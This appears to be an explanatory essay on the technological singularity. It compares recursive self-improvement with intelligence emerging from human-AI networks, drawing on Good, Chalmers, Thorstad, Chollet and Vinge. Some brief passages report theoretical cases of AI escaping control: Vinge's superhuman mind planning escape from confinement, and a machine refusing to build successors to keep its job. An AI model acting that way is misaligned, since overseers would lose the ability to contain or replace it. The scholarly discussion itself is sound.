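# Self-improving AI and emergent intelligence as two drivers of a technological singularity

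## What a singularity, an intelligence explosion and emergent intelligence are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence changes the world so much that earlier expectations no longer apply. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and in 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to speak of it in the present tense. In most versions, something more intelligent than any human must appear first, and the literature describes at least two ways this could happen.

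Suppose an AI laboratory has its current system design the next one. The new system is a slightly better designer, so the one after it arrives sooner and is better again. After some rounds, the laboratory has a machine that outthinks everyone who works there. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would lead to this kind of runaway improvement. The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors, and the improved systems then do the same work better.

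Suppose that no laboratory manages this. Instead, millions of people work alongside AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The people and agents pass problems to one another, check one another's results and keep shared records. Over the years, the network comes to solve problems that no person or AI agent in it could solve alone, although nobody set out to build a superhuman mind and nobody can identify a single one within it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect something close to this. They think the rival picture of a "single, titanic mind" improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more cautious, listing the "potentially emergent" coordination of many human-level AI agents as one plausible pathway to superhuman intelligence.

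The literature has no standard names for these two scenarios, and they may not be separate events, because the laboratory in the first is already a network of people and machines, and the network in the second would presumably use some of its ability to improve the AI inside it.

### The basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in intelligence in which each gain speeds up the next. Evans and his coauthors apply the term more broadly, to the growth of primate groups, to language and to writing, because each produced a new and larger social unit of thinking. Under the narrower definition, these count only if each gain sped up the next.

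The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it runs on, which could be, for example, a digital computer, "an ensemble of networked computers" or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they perform tasks that no individual can, he did not consider them intellects, and he noted that they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

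The exclusion matters for the second scenario because a network of people and machines is more like the scientific community than like a computer. If such collectives are excluded only because they are slow and uneven, better technology could make them qualify as superintelligent, but no improvement in performance would be enough if they are excluded because they are not intellects at all. A reader in an online discussion of Bostrom's later work, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, raised a related puzzle. When applied to collectives, "superintelligence" seemed to mean greatly outperforming today's collectives, which have been improving for a long time, rather than greatly outperforming a human being.

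The terms "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" are more useful if the first means a process and the second means the point in history to which that process may lead. The philosopher David Thorstad writes of such a point as a discontinuity after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. Some philosophers treat the two terms as synonyms. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article of his, defines both as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. That definition would rule out in advance a singularity in which a network changed the world beyond recognition without any generation of systems designing the next.

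In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for instance by growing without bound, as 1/(T − t) does when t approaches T. Applied literally to technology, the term would mean infinite progress in finite time. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term and remarked that few people, if any, find this one plausible. He also regretted the name because it has encouraged critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

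### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that both seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

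Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. His account of it does not mention superhuman minds. In the sentence just before, he quotes von Neumann's fear that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosity come to an end. Ulam does not explain the phrase "essential singularity", which may be a technical term or only a figure of speech. In complex analysis, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Read in that strict sense, the phrase would suggest a breakdown of regular behavior more than infinite speed.

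Superhuman intelligence became part of the idea later. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and noted that von Neumann seemed to mean "normal progress". Vinge considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it, technology would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought that several routes could lead to it, including computers and improved human minds. The word therefore already had two meanings when it became popular, and one of them didn't require superhuman intelligence.

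### Three schools

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he founded. He described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school. Sandberg credits the underlying division to a 1998 paper by Bostrom.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
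| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to far above the human level before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

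The core claims can all be true together, and Yudkowsky holds that they support one another. If technology is speeding up, people may soon have the means to improve on human intelligence, and improved intelligence would speed technology up further.

The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make forecasts for 2099. Such forecasts depend on what those minds will do, which the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace, while the explosion school expects it to jump to the speed of electronics. The event-horizon and explosion claims conflict less plainly, and Yudkowsky does not spell out how. The strong event-horizon claim rules out forecasts about superhuman minds, including the certainty that they will improve rapidly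 until they reach physical limits.

These distinctions help in comparing the 2026 announcements about the singularity, which rely on quite different evidence. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Incorporations through Stripe's Atlas service had more than doubled, and new business sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. These figures are signs of accelerating change, not evidence of superhuman minds. In *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, finds it evident that the singularity is in its "early stages" and points to AI that has begun to work at the frontier of human science. The investor Steven Boykey Sidley, in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), applies the test of an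 intelligence explosion, asking whether the AI model Claude will design and write its own next version with only peripheral human oversight.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom TechCentral also quotes, objects that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Vinge made the same complaint about von Neumann. The objection weakens Stripe's evidence much more than Sidley's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". But Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in a June 2025 essay, and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

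None of the three schools distinguishes between AI that improves itself in a laboratory and intelligence that emerges from a network. Either can lead to acceleration or an event horizon. Even the explosion school does not require machine intelligence, since Yudkowsky illustrates its core claim with people who use brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. Emergent intelligence is closer to another meaning in Sandberg's list, "phase transition", which covers shifts to new forms of organization. One such shift is a metasystem transition, in which separate systems join into a larger one with a new level of control above them, as happened in the evolution of multicellular life. Sandberg separately lists "emergence of superintelligence", but there "emergence" means little more than arrival.

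### Three senses of "emergent"

In the study of complex systems, an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. A single molecule of water has no pressure and does not flow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, also require that the whole have a new, shorter description that still predicts its behavior without the details of the parts. Fluid dynamics meets this requirement because engineers can predict a flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden. An emergent intelligence is then one that a group has and its members lack. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was". The example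 shows a whole doing something that none of its parts understands, but a skeptic could still doubt that a grain accounting system is intelligent.

"Emergent" can also mean unplanned. Vinge expected the event that sets off the singularity to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Those researchers could be working on a single machine, so an unplanned superintelligence need not be a collective one. Evans and his coauthors want engineers to build societies of AI agents in which brainstorming and structured conflict are "designed features". Such a society could have abilities that no member has, even though it was planned.

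The two senses are easy to confuse because, as Krakauer and colleagues note, people rarely call engineered systems emergent, since their makers aimed at the overall behavior from the start. For brains, economies and other systems that learn or adapt, Krakauer and colleagues ask that a claim of emergence describe both the global property and the local mechanism that produces it. It is reasonable to ask the same of the second scenario, because saying that intelligence will "emerge" from a billion interacting agents explains little without describing how the agents affect one another and what the whole system can then do.

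Machine learning has a third usage. In a 2022 paper, Wei and others called an ability of a language model emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the definition that academic authors use most. In a well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, because some become gradual when success is measured on a finer scale. Like the first sense, this usage goes back to "More is Different", a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, which Wei's paper drew on according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences. But the machine-learning usage covers only how a model's scores change with its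 size. It leaves open whether an ability belongs to a group or to a member, and whether anyone intended a superhuman mind, which are the points on which the laboratory and the network differ.

### Four questions

As told above, the two scenarios differ in several ways at once. Four questions take the differences one at a time.

- By what route does intelligence first pass the human level? A training run that yields a machine better than every researcher is one route, and a brain implant that lifts a person's reasoning above everyone else's is another.
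- What is the driver, the feedback that keeps intelligence rising afterwards? Each AI system might design a better one, or each new member might make a network more useful and so draw in further members.
- What is the carrier, the thing that has the superhuman intelligence? It could be one machine in a data center, one enhanced person, or a research community of thousands of people and programs.
- How local are the gains? One company might pull months ahead of all others, or every company might have the same improved tools within weeks. Sandberg marks a similar contrast between the takeoff of a single entity or small group and the broad evolution of the whole economy.

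The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. For example, people with brain implants might be the first to exceed human-level intelligence and then build AI systems that improve themselves. The route would then be human enhancement, and the driver would be recursive self-improvement. Or a single laboratory might run ten thousand copies of one AI system and have them work together on its successor. That project would have the driver of the first scenario and, if the copies achieve together what none could alone, the carrier of the second.

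## Good's argument: machines that design better machines

Good's argument that machines could set off an intelligence explosion is best known from a paragraph he published in 1965. He had held the idea for more than a decade, and cited his 1951 book review as an early statement of it. He gave a fuller version in a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory, which was mostly about artificial neurons and was published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would leave all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give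 them the aim of serving human beings.

He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

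### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this remark into an argument, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
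4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's move to "even better machines" skips a step. If a machine surpasses people at design, it can design better machines than people can, but Good needs it to design machines better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step in the 2010 article that drew the 26 commentaries. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. Since it is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and to the one after that.

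A second difficulty is that Good compares the machine with "any man", but computers are designed by teams of engineers who rely on suppliers, factories and the published work of strangers. A machine could outdo each engineer on the team that built it and still be a worse designer than the whole team. Good does require the machine to be "far" better than any individual, so it might also outdo the team, and a team of such machines might do what one could not. But the definition alone does not guarantee that the machine will be a better designer than the people who designed it together.

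The docility proviso applies only to the claim about the last invention. The explosion could happen even with a disobedient machine. Chalmers ends his quotation of the paragraph just before the proviso, which makes Good sound more confident of a happy outcome than he was. Good put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at about a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might help humanity survive indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

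The argument also assumes that someone will build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied, without giving a calculation, that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He thought that most of the difficulty would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape, and that the rest of the way would be comparatively short. He considered it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure is not evidence about what such a machine could do once built.

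### People and machines together, and machines in teams

Until that machine arrived, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together. Others called this relationship "symbiotic", but he preferred "biomechanical". His main example was a chess player who uses a computer as rough paper. The computer does routine calculation faster and more accurately, while the player supplies the imagination. Good thought such partnerships might achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work.

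Good treated the partnership between people and computers as a stage before the intelligence explosion. He did not suggest that the partnership could produce an explosion by itself, but his reasoning does not rule this out. If people and computers together design a better computer, and that computer makes them better designers, they already form a self-improving loop without an ultraintelligent machine.

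Good's 1965 argument refers to one machine, but he had earlier considered several. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected machines to communicate with one another so that they could act as a single machine. He thought they would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on speech, a slow medium. If the communication were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves. So he would accept a team in place of a single machine, as long as its members exchanged information quickly enough.

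The 1962 essay also depends less on machines than the famous paragraph does. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people. In that case, the main hope for an "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would be specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to get machines past the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. By "explosive" he meant only much faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, a weaker claim than growth that keeps speeding itself up.

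### Chalmers's reconstruction

Good argued in a single sentence that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers divided this progression into three levels of machine intelligence and argued for each separately.

| Level | Definition | Why Chalmers expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | The brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight |
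| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | People will probably reach AI by a method that they can go on improving |
| AI++, or superintelligence | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | Each system can create a significantly more intelligent one |

He expected the first level within centuries and each of the others within decades of the one before. All of this holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters would include a nuclear war or a decision by people or machines not to continue. He thought lack of motivation or active prevention was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

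The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain in a computer is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers who reach human-level AI that way could then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. This makes Bowden's objection easier to answer, because a method that stopped at the human level would be an expensive substitute for having children, but an extendible one would soon go past that level.

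The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and supposes that AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀. He argues that AI₁ should then be able to create systems δ times as intelligent as any that AI₀ could create. Its successor, AI₂, will therefore be at least δ times as intelligent as AI₁, and after n generations the total gain will be at least δⁿ. With a gain of 10% per generation, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

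Good's argument assumes that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good's premises establish at most that each machine can improve on the last, but an explosion also requires that the improvements do not shrink too fast. In one of Chalmers's examples of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said, but even if the series continued forever, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began.

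In defense of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10% gain in ability would bring intellectual breakthroughs, so the next gain might well be larger than 10%. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between inventing the computer and producing "nothing of importance". The example is suggestive but gives the thesis limited support. Turing also had training, colleagues and a half-century of mathematical logic to build on, and one designer's success is weak evidence about whether gains would continue over dozens of generations.

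The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, growth by a constant factor appears as growth by a constant amount, so the same history no longer looks explosive. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with intuition. He also offers a version that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to program, and another that people care about and that rises with the first, such as a kind of scientific reasoning. This version avoids the dispute over whether intelligence is one thing, but it exposes another weakness, which is that programming ability might explode while the ability to cure diseases or settle wars hardly changed.

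### Faster thinking and better thinking

The word "explosion" can refer to two different processes. In a speed explosion, machines think faster and faster without thinking any better. Chalmers credits the argument for it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by designers, and that machines equal to human designers take over the job. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one calendar year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite if nothing intervened.

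Here the argument does yield a singularity in the mathematical sense, although physical limits would stop the process well before infinity. Yudkowsky later marked the 1996 article obsolete.

Chalmers treats an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, as logically independent of a speed explosion, in which each generation is faster. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last but took two years to arrive, intelligence would grow exponentially without ever becoming infinite. A speed explosion without any gain in intelligence would produce something like an ordinary engineer who gets through a century of work in an afternoon, which could still transform the world. Chalmers partly answers worries about shrinking gains by combining the two, since even a limited rise in intelligence, together with a large rise in speed, would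 have some of the effects of an explosion.

Speed helps only with the parts of design that consist of thinking. If a new chip takes three months to manufacture, a designer who thinks a thousand times faster will still wait three months for it.

### What "self" means in self-improvement

Writers use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things. A system might edit itself, for example by rewriting its own code. It might build a separate successor. Or it might belong to a population whose members together improve the next generation, although no member rewrites itself or designs a successor alone.

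Good's main argument is about machines that build their successors. He brought in self-editing in response to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. In 1962 he had suggested that it might become larger. Improvement by a population most closely resembles the work of AI companies, where many people and many copies of a model may each contribute a small part of the next model.

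An explosion requires the thing produced to add to the ability that produced it, but it does not require any particular one of these arrangements. A program that rewrites its own code to use less memory, but gets no better at rewriting code, would not cause an explosion. A thousand programs that never change their own code would still be enough for Good's conclusion if they jointly produced a thousand better programmers, who did the same in turn, and the gains held up.

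Chalmers notes that even a system far below the human level could start the loop if it could improve itself or design better systems. His theoretical example is the "Gödel machine" of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, which nobody had built when Chalmers wrote. Evolution is a looser example, since simple organisms gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction and selection, but Chalmers sets it aside because he means "creation" in a more direct sense.

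These arrangements might fail in different ways. A machine that improves itself does not create a replacement, but one that builds successors may decide, as Chalmers suggests, that creating them is against its interests. In a population of machines, a single member motivated to build something greater might be enough to keep the process going, but if that member is not the first of its kind, the others may be able to stop it.

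### Thorstad: improvements get harder to find

Among recent critics, Thorstad has gone furthest in questioning the proportionality thesis. One of his main objections, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers in any field tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later advances of the same size take more effort.

Computer chips are the standard example of improvements becoming harder to make. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, the next improvement may be more than 10% harder to make for a system that is 10% better at design, in which case each gain will be smaller than the last, as in Chalmers's example.

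One reply is that the chip engineers of 2020 had far better computers than those of 1971, but people with the same kind of brains still did most of the thinking. In Good's loop, progress makes the researchers better or more numerous, so past success can increase research effort. Historical figures of this kind measure how fast problems get harder, not how fast AI researchers would improve. The outcome depends on which is faster, and the growth models discussed later in the report give the exact condition.

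This reply keeps an explosion possible without making it likely. Thorstad's objection does show that the proportionality thesis cannot be a default assumption. Research effort usually brings diminishing returns, and anyone who expects otherwise over many generations of AI needs evidence. Chalmers himself considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. Yudkowsky is much more confident than Thorstad that an explosion can happen, but he also treats the question as one of returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he starts from Good's paragraph, frames the problem as one of growth rates under "cognitive reinvestment", the use of thinking to produce better thinking, and calls the study of those rates an open problem.

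### Chollet: it is civilization that improves itself

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that Good was wrong to locate intelligence in the individual mind, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions. No individual human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, but civilization has steadily improved its ability to solve problems and may eventually build AI through the work of billions of people over thousands of years.

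Chollet concluded that a smarter machine would be one more contributor to this process, which he said already improves itself and has not exploded. Science produces better instruments and better-trained scientists, but it uses exponentially growing resources and, in his judgment, advances at a roughly constant pace, because each advance exposes new bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks, relying largely on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If environment and culture set the limits of intelligence, a chimpanzee raised among people should come close to human ability, but it does not, because its brain is different. A change in brain design that was modest by evolutionary standards allowed humans to build a civilization that chimpanzees cannot even use. A further change in the design of minds might therefore matter as much.

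The comparison with chimpanzees defeats the strong form of Chollet's claim, that better minds would make little difference. It is less effective against the weaker claim that better minds are not enough on their own. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before they had writing, so evidently they also needed time to accumulate knowledge. A new AI system could avoid that wait by starting from the written record of the civilization that built it. It would still depend on laboratories, chip factories and electricity for whatever it could not settle by thought.

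Chollet and Good also disagree less than their titles suggest. Chollet describes a system whose products make it better at producing, as Good's argument requires, but his system is a civilization. He denies that an explosion will follow because of a separate claim about bottlenecks, which is close to Thorstad's. Someone could accept that it is civilization that improves itself and still expect an explosion once machines do much of its research.

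However, Chollet's point about teams does apply to Good's definition. If the real designer of computers is a large part of industrial civilization, a machine that outdoes every individual has not yet outdone the designer. It would have to replace the whole arrangement, or join it and speed it up. Chalmers's formal version of the argument allows for the second possibility, perhaps unintentionally, because his chain of creators begins with "Let AI₀ be us", which makes humanity the first designer.

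### Does the designer have to be a machine?

Chalmers also considers enhanced human brains as a path to greater-than-human intelligence. People might enhance their brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes, implants or even education, or use tools so sophisticated that brain and tools together form an "extended mind". An enhanced person might discover further enhancements that nobody else could have found, and so begin a series of ever more intelligent people. Chalmers stipulates that minds with nonbiological parts count as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be an AI+ by definition. The reasoning about successive enhancements would apply just as well to a wholly biological person.

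He nevertheless expects brain enhancement to be at best a first stage. Biological tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may limit how far anyone can improve it. At some point, people would either do away with the biological core or design entirely new systems. Good's specially bred geniuses would also improve slowly, since each round would take a human generation.

Good's argument would also apply to an enhanced person or a network of people and programs if two conditions held. There must be a method of improving the system that does not soon stop working, and the improved system must be better at improving its own kind by a margin that does not shrink too quickly. Machines are the favored candidate because they seem likely to meet these conditions. Engineers can inspect, change and copy software within minutes, which no one can do with a brain.

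Good's argument applies less obviously to a network. He assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would design machines, but it is less clear that a network would design better networks. A scientific community, for example, may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, yet be no better than its predecessors at organizing scientific communities. Good's reasoning would apply to such a community only if its greater collective ability improved its members, its tools or the way it works together, and did so again with each round.

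## Vinge's several routes and later lists of routes

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's account of the intelligence explosion but thought that a machine was only one of several things that could set it off. He listed them in the original version of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Other writers have since drawn up their own lists. Some cover ways of reaching superhuman intelligence, others cover the kinds of being that might have it, and several cover both.

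### The four means

Vinge named four "means" by which science might create greater-than-human intelligence:

1. People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
3. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that it is reasonable to consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
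4. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge counted the variety of routes as a reason for confidence that the singularity would come, presumably because one route might succeed where another failed. That reasoning works only if the routes can fail independently, and all of them except biology depend on better computer hardware. He also based his forecast on the steady progress of hardware, writing that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

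Vinge considered how hardware might fall short. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could have put the computers of the day a factor of ten billion behind the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have very powerful machines, but none would wake up, and the result would be both a golden age and "an end of progress". This hardware limit would have blocked three of his four means.

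The four entries also differ in kind. Better interfaces and better biology are routes by which people might raise intelligence. "Awake" computers and networks are things that might end up with that intelligence, and Vinge says little in the list about how they would get it. A network could pass the human level because its programs improved, because its users learned to work together better, or because enough people joined.

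### One runaway

Vinge expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, whichever means produced that intelligence first. He saw no reason why this progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the world itself. People can simulate the results of their actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Beings that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

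Vinge quoted Good's famous paragraph and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine like the one Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge added new routes and darker consequences to Good's argument but not a second driver, which matters for anyone who cites him in support of an alternative to recursive self-improvement. He thought the first superhuman intelligence might be a network or an improved person, but after that he expected intelligent entities to create more intelligent ones, as Good did.

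Vinge's analogy with evolution fits computers better than it fits some of his other routes to superhuman intelligence. Faster hardware runs simulations faster, but a person with better genes still thinks with neurons and may wait years for biologists to find the next improvement. Vinge seems to have assumed that superhuman intelligence of any kind would be good at producing more of itself. He did not argue separately that each route would lead to a runaway.

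The same assumption explains why Vinge describes the essence of the singularity in two different ways. Early in the essay, he says it is superhumanity. Later, he writes of "the intellectual runaway that is the essence of the Singularity". Superhumanity could occur without a runaway. Suppose a drug made a thousand people far more brilliant than anyone before them, and they transformed physics and medicine but found no way to make anyone more brilliant still. The singularity would have happened by the first description but not by the second.

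### AI and intelligence amplification

Vinge wrote that when people talk about creating superhuman beings, they are usually imagining an AI project. He wanted them to take computer networks and human-computer interfaces just as seriously, although these seemed more mundane. He called this second approach intelligence amplification (IA). In his view, every improvement in people's ability to find and share information was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, though most of the developers responsible did not recognize it as one. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

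IA covers both individuals, such as a scientist with a better display, and groups, such as a team with shared databases and new rules for meetings. Vinge called such a team a "combination organism" and suggested designing software for it with that in mind. He also proposed art programs and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and organizers later held such tournaments. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and that people vastly underestimated it. The contrast between AI and IA differs from the contrast between one machine and a network, since IA might produce a single brilliant person with a computer.

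Vinge considered IA very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI, mainly because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems for humans. Building on what people can already do should be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that match them in full. He also cited what he called a conjectural precedent. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on crystal growth, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. On this view, new forms of life have often started as additions to old ones.

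The main argument depends on the premise that engineers must understand human intelligence before they can build a machine that matches it. That premise has held up poorly, because today's leading AI systems acquire their abilities through training on huge amounts of data, and their developers understand only part of how they work.

Vinge's argument also fits some kinds of IA better than others. He thought a 100-bit-per-second link to the brain was feasible and would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and then place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. He wrote that the problem would become "vastly more intractable" if the link added to the brain's existing pathways instead of using one of them. Building the most powerful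 interfaces would therefore require a detailed understanding of the brain, which IA was supposed to avoid. His argument is stronger for networks and ordinary software, which leave the brain as it is.

Vinge had hoped to find that IA was also clearly safer, since it would let people take part in what was coming, but he concluded that he could not promise this. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly. A creature that engineers designed from scratch might be much more benign. He did not think that AI was safe either, and listed human extinction among the possible results. He said only that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

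Vinge wrote that advances in AI would often have applications in intelligence amplification (IA), and vice versa, and he did not ask anyone to choose between the two approaches.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways in which a mind could be superhuman. One, weak superhumanity, is human-level thinking at a much higher speed. He introduced it to argue that nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. A person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could spend years planning an escape, and each of those years would last about 32 seconds for the masters.

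Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge said he could not describe it precisely, but he thought the difference was profound. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of "doggy living". He thought many people who speculated about superintelligence had only the weak kind in mind and would make better guesses by considering the strong kind.

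Two of Vinge's guesses about strongly superhuman minds bear on the difference between a machine and a network. He expected such a mind to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler agents, and he thought some of its components would be very competent themselves. He also expected these minds to communicate at widely varying bandwidths, far above that of speech, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. Their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem, and he wrote that the bandwidth of a connection might determine where one self ended and another began.

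If this is right, it may matter little in the end whether the first superhuman intelligence is one computer or many, because a single machine would come to contain a society and a network with fast enough connections would come to resemble a single mind. Good had similarly thought in 1962 that machines in close communication could count as one or several. But Vinge is describing minds well past the human level. At the start, connections between people are slow, and a network that includes them is easy to tell apart from a machine.

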